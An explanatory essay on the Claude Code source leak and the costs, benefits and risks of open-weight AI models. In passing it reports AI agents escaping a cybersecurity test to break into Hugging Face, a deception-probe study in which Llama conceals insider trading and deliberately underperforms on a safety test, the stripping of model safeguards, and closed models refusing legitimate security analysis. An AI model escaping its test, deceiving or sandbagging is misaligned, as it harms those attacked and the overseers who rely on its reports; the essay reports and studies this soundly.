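Anthropic quickly withdrew the faulty package and sent GitHub a takedown notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). GitHub then disabled about 8,100 repositories, or project folders, many of which contained no leaked code.

The cause was the way GitHub links copies. When a user makes a personal copy of a repository, or fork, GitHub records the connection, and the connected copies form a network. In *A Better DMCA Process*, GitHub told copyright owners to check and report each fork individually, because forks can differ greatly from the original. But if a network has more than 100 repositories and the owner states that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original does, GitHub can disable the entire network.

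The network Anthropic described in that statement included many forks of the company's own public Claude Code repository, where developers lawfully report problems and suggest improvements. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the developer known as Theo lost a fork in which he had edited only a skill, a set of written instructions for the tool. The technology writer Gergely Orosz called the takedown an abuse of the law.

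The next day, Anthropic asked GitHub to restore everything except the main repository with the leaked code and 96 forks that it listed individually. It kept its claim against only 97 of roughly 8,100 repositories. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that the wider takedown was "not intentional", and his colleague Thariq Shihipar blamed "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

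The quick retraction supports the claim that this was a mistake. But Anthropic had used the same procedure a year earlier, when its notice led to the removal of a network of 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025). Its staff could therefore have known how many repositories such a notice could take down.

GitHub applied a single takedown notice from Anthropic to thousands of repositories, although *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) and several news reports describe thousands of notices. The number of repositories was unusual for one notice. Jenkins reports that takedown notices affected 47,288 GitHub repositories in all of 2025, about six times as many as Anthropic's notice briefly disabled. No judge reviews such a notice beforehand, and the law encourages websites to act quickly by protecting those that do from liability for what their users post.

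The narrower notice still removed direct copies from GitHub, but by then the code had spread too widely to contain. IANS's *Anthropic's Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026) concluded that the takedowns had failed, partly because developers were already rewriting the program in other languages.

### Claw Code

The best-known rewrite, Claw Code, was published overnight by Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer who used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to rebuild the core of Claude Code in Python. By 2 April, 142,829 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, the project. Stars are a better measure of curiosity than of use, but very few software projects ever attract so many.

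Claw Code's makers call it a clean-room rewrite and say it contains none of Anthropic's proprietary code. In a traditional clean-room project, one team studies the original and describes what it does, and a separate team that has never seen the original writes a new program from the description. AkitaOnRails points out that Claw Code's own documentation describes studying the leaked code directly and mentions checking the new program against a stored copy. That falls well short of the traditional method, whatever a court might decide about the finished program or about copyright in code that an AI largely wrote.

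Jin said that xAI, the Anthropic competitor that makes the Grok models, had donated credit for using Grok, and that this had "greatly helped" with the rewrite. Claw Code was still online when Jenkins wrote about it on 30 April, and Barbaste and colleagues listed it among the notable coding tools in July.

### What attackers and competitors gained

Criminals used the publicity around the leak to spread malware. Trend Micro, a security company, found that within 24 hours they had set up fake GitHub repositories that offered the leaked source but delivered malware that stole passwords and other credentials. WatchGuard's *Claude Code’s Accidental Source Leak Shows How Fast Attackers Exploit Curiosity* describes the same tactic. It works with any file that many people want and can't get from an official source, so the criminals did not need to understand Claude Code or even have a copy of it.

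The code itself might help more skilled attackers. Paz worried that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help them find ways around its safeguards. Within days of the leak, according to the news site NCT, the security firm Adversa AI had found a critical flaw in Claude Code. The leak may have contributed to the discovery, but researchers regularly find flaws in programs whose source they have never seen. When defenders find a flaw first, the company can repair it before anyone is hurt.

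In late April, the OECD's incident monitor classed the leak as a hazard, not an incident. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026) found no sign of injury or rights violations by then. That is reassuring about the first month, though attackers who had learned something useful would not have advertised it.

Politicians worried more about foreign competitors. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that the United States would lose a competitive edge in national security if someone replicated Claude. The leak did not make that possible, because a competitor could copy how Claude Code manages a model's work but would still need a model as good as Claude.

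The value of the harness on its own is harder to judge. Claude Code was earning an estimated $2.5 billion a year, and heise's *Claude Code Leak* called the code a gold mine for competitors. Live in the Future reports that Paul Price, founder of the security company Code Wall, thought the leak was "more embarrassing than detrimental".

Barbaste and colleagues provide some evidence for Price's view. They compared Claude Code with ten other tools, including Mini-SWE-Agent, whose basic design takes only about 100 lines of code. Its developers reported that it solved at least 74 per cent of the problems on a common programming test, compared with a reported 72.7 per cent for Claude Code. The two tools ran with different models and settings, so the scores don't show which tool is better. But they suggest that a good model can solve many problems with very little software around it, and that much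 of a large harness serves other purposes, such as safety, convenience and connections to other programs.

Competitors also had lawful examples to study. OpenAI, Google and Mistral all developed their coding tools in public, so a start-up could read their code to see how a professional harness worked. Only the leak revealed Anthropic's particular solutions and a list of its unannounced features.

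By July, competitors were openly copying Claude Code. Codex had adopted the same names for hooks, the points at which users can run their own scripts, and could import users' sessions and settings from Claude Code. OpenHands, an open-source tool, could read Claude Code's plugin format. Barbaste and colleagues do not attribute any of this to the leak, and competitors would not have needed it. The hook names and plugin format could not have been secret, because users have to type the names into their own settings and plugin developers have to know the format.

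The leak's clearest later benefit is to research. An earlier study of coding tools left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source. After the leak, Barbaste and colleagues could examine it alongside its main competitors, but they had to rely on the March snapshot. By July, Anthropic had reached version 2.1.206, and the researchers cautioned that the program customers were using might no longer match the code they had read.

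## What does the public gain from open weights?

Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral and IBM, signed it on 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. They argued that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition, give customers more control, let outsiders find flaws, help defenders against cyberattacks and keep power from concentrating in a few hands. They also conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

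Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the letter had 235 signers by 2 August. Most of them earn more when good models are free. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which is the same letter with later signers added, lists AMD and Intel, which make chips that run the models, and Amazon and CoreWeave, which rent out such chips. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten host open-weight models for paying customers. Software companies such as Notion and Zoom buy AI for their own products and would like to pay less for it. Google and OpenAI are harder to explain, because both compete mainly with closed models, though they also publish smaller open-weight ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the two companies held back at first and signed over the following weekend.

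Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Published weights nearly meet both conditions. Amodei agreed with the signers that open weights widen access, give customers control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". He disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He opposed banning them and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

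Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it keeps Claude's weights secret and sells access. In June, as the company prepared to go public, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that customers were balking at their bills. Matt Rogers, who runs a company called Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. Opposing the ban counts in his favor, but the tests he wants could still suit closed developers better, because they can respond to a bad result by adding filters on their own servers.

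### Cheaper access

Anyone who runs an open-weight model pays for the computing but not for the model. This makes AI available to people whom no vendor would find worth serving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava with a model small enough to run offline on a phone.

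The letter's signers offer open-source software as the precedent. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School estimated its value in two ways (quoted in Willison, 2025). They put the cost of rewriting the most widely used open-source programs once at $4.15 billion. Their second estimate is $8.8 trillion, which the Open Logistics Foundation explains as the cost if every company using those programs had to buy or develop its own replacements. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the second estimate.

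The larger estimate is about 2,100 times the smaller because it counts the same program again for each company that uses it. Without free software, a vendor would more likely write each program once and sell it to thousands of customers, so $8.8 trillion probably overstates the loss by a wide margin. The estimate also covers ordinary software, which programmers can repair line by line, and is weak evidence about model weights.

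*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives a more direct estimate, based on prices and use on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Open models cost about 84 per cent less than closed ones and typically matched the best of them on benchmarks within three to six months, yet closed models still processed 80 per cent of the tokens. If customers had switched to an open model wherever one was both cheaper and higher-scoring than the closed model they used, total spending would have fallen by roughly 70 per cent. In an estimated market of $35.1 billion, that would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. Other ways of scaling up the result give savings of between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

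That figure is what customers could have saved but did not. Nagle and Yue also ran the calculation in reverse, moving users of open models to closed ones, and estimated that open models were already providing a benefit of between $350 million and $1.23 billion. Their data cover just under 1 per cent of the market, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are unusually willing to try open models. The method judges models by price and test scores, so it leaves out reliability, trust and the cost of switching, any of which might be a good reason to pay more. Nagle is also affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter.

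Customers have since moved in the direction he and Yue recommended. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models processed 31 per cent of the service's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money. Together the two shares imply that customers spent about ten times as much per token on closed models:

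(0.75 ÷ 0.22) ÷ (0.25 ÷ 0.78) ≈ 10.6.

Part of that gap arises because the models are used for different work. Programs that act as agents send 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens. They reread their own files and notes at every step, and customers pick cheap models for that kind of bulk reading. A token share therefore measures the volume of text and is a poor measure of how much people value the answers.

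Other services show the same trend at lower levels. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports 56 per cent for August on a gateway run by Vercel, a web-hosting company. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the share among business customers of the data company Databricks rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in November. Databricks counts only models that it hosts. Vercel and Databricks both signed the letter and sell access to open-weight models, but they would find it hard to invent a shift of this size. The Databricks figure is probably the better guide to use in large companies. None of the three services can count models that people run at home.

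Running a model costs money even when its weights are free. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of hardware and computing, which 27 per cent mentioned. Developers were also 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into finished products than closed ones.

### Competition

A closed model has one seller, sometimes with a few licensed partners. Once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model, and buyers can compare hosts on price and speed alone. The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year. In August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. According to Mozilla, this was the first increase in an open model's list price. DeepSeek's customers could look for another host running the same model, whereas Anthropic's customers would have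 had to change models to avoid a similar rise.

OpenRouter's average price per token fell by 84 per cent between January and November 2026. Competition explains only part of the drop, because the average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models or send more text that the host has already stored.

At the top of the market, open weights have put less pressure on prices. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes closed developers as making their money from the most valuable knowledge work, while open models spread more slowly through the rest of the economy. Test results fit that description. On a set of professional tasks graded by experts, Mozilla found Claude Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. A gap of that size means that graders would prefer Fable's work in about 63 per cent of comparisons:

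1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63.

A law firm might pay several times the price for that advantage. In September, Mozilla estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones, so any particular advantage may not last long.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated from Hugging Face data that a developer's short-term benefits from openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be counting on later returns. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that if the accusations of distillation are true, open models largely depend on work that closed developers paid for. He also suspects that Chinese industrial policy plays a part, but admits that outsiders can only guess how large. Buyers benefit from low prices whoever covers the costs, but they can't assume that the next model will be free. Leading companies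 may also invest less if cheap copies take enough of their revenue.

### Control and privacy

People who run a model on their own machines don't have to send their documents to anybody. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, calls a closed provider's promises of confidentiality "parchment guarantees", whereas with an open model the protection is technical. Brooks, who used to run public policy at Stability AI, also argues that a hospital or a court knows its own needs better than a distant developer does, and can fine-tune a model to meet them if it has the weights. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, though many of these were surely experiments that nobody else used.

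This argument applies fully only to those who own or directly control the hardware. A customer who uses Kimi K3 through a commercial host sends every prompt to that host, much as Anthropic's customers send theirs to Anthropic, though the customer can choose a host in a particular country or one that offers a stricter contract. Anyone who runs a private server is also responsible for its security, and 26 per cent of the developers in Mozilla's survey listed security, privacy or compliance among their difficulties with open models. Closed providers commonly include the certifications that a hospital or bank would ask for. An intelligence agency would reasonably want its own copy of a model, but a small clinic with no technical staff may well be safer with a good contract than with a badly maintained server.

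### Outside scrutiny and safety research

Some safety research is impossible without a model's weights. An ordinary API returns text, while the weights also let a researcher record the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally to produce each token) and change them to see what happens.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, did work of this kind in 2025. They wanted to know whether a model's activations reveal that it is deceiving someone even when its answer looks harmless. Using Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, they collected activations from examples of honest and dishonest answers and trained a simple detector, called a linear probe, to tell them apart. The probe computes

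score = **w** · **h** + *b*,

where **h** is the list of activations at one layer of the model, and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b* so that deceptive answers score higher. The researchers then tried it on situations that it had not been trained on, including one in which Llama conceals insider trading and one in which it deliberately does badly on a safety test. They set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat answers. At that setting it caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive ones. They still judged it too weak to rely on as a defence. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could run the same experiment on those companies' best models without their help.

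Researchers now use open weights routinely. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a survey of language-model research, found that 44.0 per cent of the 2026 papers that used a single family of models used an open-weight one. Of the papers that used several families, 87.2 per cent included at least one open-weight family. These figures show how useful open weights are to science but not how often they were essential, since many of the studies could have used a proprietary model through an API.

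The signers of the letter expect a broad community to find weaknesses, build safeguards and improve the models. Amodei objects that, after a discovery, nobody has to install a safeguard on a copy they run themselves, and a person who intends harm will not. Publishing weights does most to improve general understanding of how models work, which developers can apply to the next model, open or closed. It does much less to make the published model safe.

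Researchers can also study only the models available to them. A probe that works on Llama may fail on a larger model with different training, and researchers can't determine from the weights alone what was in the training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists this among the open questions about how much science gains from weights without documentation. A closed developer could meet most of the technical need by letting outsiders run approved experiments on its servers, but it would then choose who studies its model, and perhaps which questions they ask.

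### Help for defenders

The best evidence for the signers' claim about cybersecurity comes from Hugging Face, one of the signers. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, whose staff then had to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis involved submitting many real attack commands, and that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

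The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. Hugging Face says that using AI for the analysis let it finish in hours what would usually take days, and that none of the stolen credentials in the logs left its systems during the analysis. SC Media quotes its advice that other defenders have a capable model tested and ready before an incident. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf later called for open-weight models built specifically for defence, according to 鲍 in *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*.

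Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the refusals did happen, and other security teams could easily run into them too. Another remedy is for closed developers to approve security teams in advance for a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did when it gave selected companies access to Mythos. This only helps organisations that have already been approved, and Hugging Face, which hosts models for much of the industry, apparently had no such arrangement when it needed one.

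Attackers can download GLM-5.2 too. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommends local models to investigators and adds that criminals are probably already using them to avoid commercial restrictions. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how quickly they can act on what they learn. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, though many users will be slow to install the fix. Amodei fears that in biology, a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. The signers were writing mainly about computer security, so they and Amodei could each be right about the risks they had in mind. If so, testing models for particular dangers before release, which Brooks is also willing to consider, makes more sense than one rule about openness for every kind of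 capability.

### Concentration of power

The owner of a widely used closed model can raise its price, change its behavior or refuse a customer. If most of the economy comes to depend on two or three such models, their owners will have a great deal of power over everyone else. Brooks calls this prospect "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent their tools from a few companies. The signers add that when there are only a few closed models, a breach or failure in one could affect everybody.

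So far, use has shifted quickly between developers of open models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Meta's share of tokens on the hosting platforms it tracked fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, as customers moved to a changing group of Chinese models. But the new leaders are concentrated in China, whose models processed at least 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Use in science is even more concentrated, with Qwen alone accounting for half of the open-weight choices in the single-family papers counted by *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*.

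A developer that dominates through open weights has less power than a closed provider with the same share. Alibaba can't switch off the copies of Qwen on other people's servers or raise the price of running them. But it decides what the next Qwen will be like and whether to publish it, and users may not notice biases in the current one. Jamison and Yu's results suggest that developers accept losses now in the hope of attracting users who will matter later, and a company with that plan has reason to stop publishing its weights once it has succeeded. Brooks concedes that firms may share their best models only for a time.

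Open-source software depends on a small group as well. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that about 3,000 programmers wrote the code that provides 96 per cent of its value to users. If one of them quits, somebody else can take over the program with an ordinary computer, but taking over the training of a model like Kimi K3 requires a huge budget. Open weights spread the ability to use and modify existing models much more widely than the ability to make new ones.

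### Which of these gains a leak delivers

A leak lets individuals use the model privately and for free if their hardware can run it, as the LLaMA leak did for hobbyists with laptops. But all of the savings that Nagle and Yue estimated come from hosts selling access openly, which reputable hosts won't do with a leaked model. A leak would therefore produce hardly any of those savings and put little pressure on prices.

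Businesses gain the least. CSET notes that worries about intellectual property and licence terms can deter companies from using even models that developers released deliberately. A leaked model has no licence at all, which kept businesses from building on the leaked LLaMA.

Leaked models also lack practical support. In Mozilla's survey, 24 per cent of developers complained about maintenance and updates for open models, 22 per cent about the lack of specialised support and 17 per cent about poor documentation. Those were mostly models whose developers wanted people to use them. Nobody will announce a flaw in a leaked model or post a corrected version. Running the model offline keeps prompts private, but it doesn't make the answers trustworthy. Users have no official copy to compare the file with, so they can't easily tell whether someone has altered it, and a model with a hidden change could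 still behave normally in almost every situation.

The balance is different for researchers, because a leak could expose models they cannot otherwise examine. Goldowsky-Dill's method would work as well on stolen weights as on Llama's, and a result about a leading closed model might matter more to the public. But the work would be harder to trust and build on, because the files might be as doubtful as Numbat's and anyone repeating the experiment would need the same illicit copy. Many universities would not allow the project.

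In cybersecurity, leaks also tend to benefit attackers more than defenders. A company in Hugging Face's position could hardly plan its emergency response around a stolen model, or tell its insurer that it had done so, while a criminal group willing to break the law could use the model freely. When a developer publishes a model, attackers and defenders can at least use it on equal legal terms.

Leaks may also make companies less willing to share models with researchers, though nobody seems to have measured this. The senators' criticism of Meta after the LLaMA leak could have discouraged a cautious company from sharing at all, but Meta released its next generation of models to the public, and Mistral kept releasing open models after the Miqu leak.

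Leaks may do the most damage to the middle option between open and closed release, where a company sends its weights to a few hundred trusted people. A company that expects the weights to leak has little reason to share them this way. It may as well publish them if it is content for the public to have the model, and otherwise it can give researchers a login to its own servers. But Stanford's researchers could not have made and shared Alpaca as they did through a login, and Apollo's could not have read Llama's activations through an ordinary API. To support such research without releasing the weights, a company would have to build a service that lets outsiders look inside the model without taking a copy.

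## What harm can public weights do that other tools cannot?

The freedom that let Apollo's researchers study Llama is just as useful to criminals, who can run a downloaded model without being monitored and train it to stop refusing requests. But people committed fraud, wrote malware and faked photographs long before anyone could download a language model, and some now use closed models for the same purposes. To blame public weights for a harm, a critic has to show that the harm would be rarer or milder without them.

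### Marginal risk, worked through one example

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this difference the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the weights public − expected harm without them.

The harm that public weights add depends on what people could do without them. A model that repeats facts from Wikipedia gives nothing new to a person with a web browser. Compared with a closed model, public weights add only the misuse that the closed model's provider would have stopped, which may be less than the provider advertises.

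Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps. One of their examples is sexual images made of people without their consent.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out. Here, individuals and small online groups alter photographs of people they know or of public figures.
2. Describe the risk that already exists. People have long made such images in Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
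3. Describe the existing defences. Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removal across several platforms. The editing software has spread too widely for anyone to control.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. People can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and others can then use the adapted model without any skill in photo editing. A closed developer can block such requests. There are also documented cases with real victims.
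5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so withdrawing them is hopeless. Platforms can still act against the images and against models made to depict particular people, and new laws could punish those who make them, though anonymous and encrypted channels would limit the effect.
6. State the assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones they already have.

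Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerably to this risk, and later evidence supports that conclusion. In a 2025 interim update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This is the best-documented harm from public weights. Because it doesn't require an advanced model, a leak of a new image model would probably make it only slightly worse.

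The same six steps gave a different result for software that finds security flaws automatically. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies had neither demonstrated an added risk nor ruled one out.

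The framework offers no way to weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, as its makers acknowledge. It is also easy to misuse, because a developer can compare a new model only with the open models already available and truthfully report a small increase in risk. If ten developers in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points, the total increase is twenty points, although no single release looked alarming. Comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date as well would reveal the total.

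### The case for holding back

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued for more caution. They accepted that openness had served software and most AI well, but expected some highly capable models to arrive soon whose risks could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of publishing them.

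Seger and colleagues based their argument on a difference between software and AI. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, a programmer can fix it and distribute the fix, so publicity tends to help defenders. The danger from an AI model often lies in what a user does with it to someone else, and fixing the model does not protect the victim. They therefore recommended assessing the risks before release, and suggested alternatives such as releasing models in stages and giving vetted researchers access.

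Kapoor and colleagues counted Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks among the six incomplete analyses because it lacked evidence of marginal risk. That was fair, but Seger and colleagues were writing about models that did not exist yet, so they could not have had such evidence. The two groups differed mainly over what to do until it exists. A developer can publish private weights later but cannot recall them once they are public. This is a good reason to wait when the possible harm is very severe, but not to wait indefinitely, because the public loses the benefits of openness in the meantime and somebody can always imagine a new danger.

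Developers have since published the weights of many models far more capable than any open or closed model that existed in 2023, and no publicly known catastrophe has followed. But in cybersecurity, researchers can now measure a danger that Seger and colleagues could only predict.

### Cyberattacks

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it for this by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime.

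Researchers at Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model their company had withheld from the public in April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that both can build complete exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) without human help. On a test that used known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). Chance could easily explain this difference of about 1.5 percentage points, since its standard error would be about 2.3 points if the attempts were independent.

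On a second test, of 100 tasks involving open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent and Mythos Preview 6 per cent. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. One researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

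Z.ai's two weeks of extra work did not produce strong safeguards. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when open models look dangerous, but the result is plausible. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found that refusals hardly hindered its tests of two earlier open models.

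These results weaken the low estimate of 2024. Kapoor and colleagues had said that the estimate assumed defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Defenders did get Mythos Preview first, but the balance looks much less secure now that anyone can download a model that builds exploits by itself.

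A model that succeeds in a test may still fail in a real attack. Anthropic's targets existed only for the experiment, and AISI's simulated networks have no security staff trying to remove the intruder. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, as observing that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Its weights had been public for more than a month. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

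### Models without safeguards

Once one person reverses a public model's refusal training and uploads the result, anyone can download it. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, but other similarly advertised models remained, and the company did not explain the difference. A model without safeguards is not necessarily meant for crime. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the resulting model is just "an answering machine". Security staff sometimes need a model that will examine real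 attack code, as Hugging Face's own investigators did in July.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, said that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone is different. The ready-made versions add the most risk from people with bad intentions and little skill. How much risk they add in practice is unknown. The figure of 6,500 counts uploads, not users or crimes, and one person can upload many slightly different versions of the same model.

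Users of public weights can cause some harm without meaning to. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning a model on harmless, commonly used data can accidentally weaken its safety training. They also point out that users of open weights can remove the hidden marks that identify text or pictures as AI-generated, whereas a closed provider can add them to all its output. The framework, which Z.ai helped to write, recommends stricter limits for open models than for closed ones because developers lose most of their other controls on release.

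### Biology

The most feared misuse is a biological weapon, for which the evidence is less alarming but also less complete. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the company tried to find out, before the release, how dangerous an attacker could make them. The team trained gpt-oss further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with OpenAI's closed o3 model and other companies' open models.

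Even after this training, gpt-oss performed below o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. On some biology tests, gpt-oss did slightly better than existing open models. OpenAI decided that the model would not substantially advance what people could already do, and released it.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model came within only 1.2 percentage points of o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Comparing a new model with other open models can hide a gradual increase in capability. OpenAI also chose the danger level, ran the tests and made the release decision. An attacker with better training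 methods might get more out of the same weights a year later.

An AI model that scores well on biology questions doesn't necessarily help somebody do laboratory work. To test whether AI helps, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models of mid-2025. Both groups attempted real laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

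The difference is not significant, and the trial is the best evidence so far that a chatbot does not turn a beginner into a capable virologist. But because only nine people finished, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help).

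The trial tested closed models, but today's best open models outperform those of mid-2025 on most tests, so a repeat with current open weights could turn out differently. The trial also provides little evidence about trained people, because its participants had little technical skill or knowledge of the field. These are two of the six attributes by which Zhang proposes describing a possible attacker before testing begins, along with organisation, equipment, money and time. A group that included an experienced biologist would need different help from a model, perhaps with one difficult step.

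David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If other people can reverse a model's refusals, a developer may do better to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material at all. Attempts to make a model forget it after training have had disappointing results. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update cites research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid the forgetting.

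Removing the material before training works better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They searched for documents containing suspicious terms, then used a model to identify which of these concerned dangerous biology. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. The filtered models did much worse on the removed subject and about as well as the others on everything else.

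The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. But they could still use the missing information if it was supplied in a prompt, for instance by a search tool. The models were also tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether a model 400 times larger could work out the missing information from ordinary science. According to the 2025 update, filtering seems to be better at preventing complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

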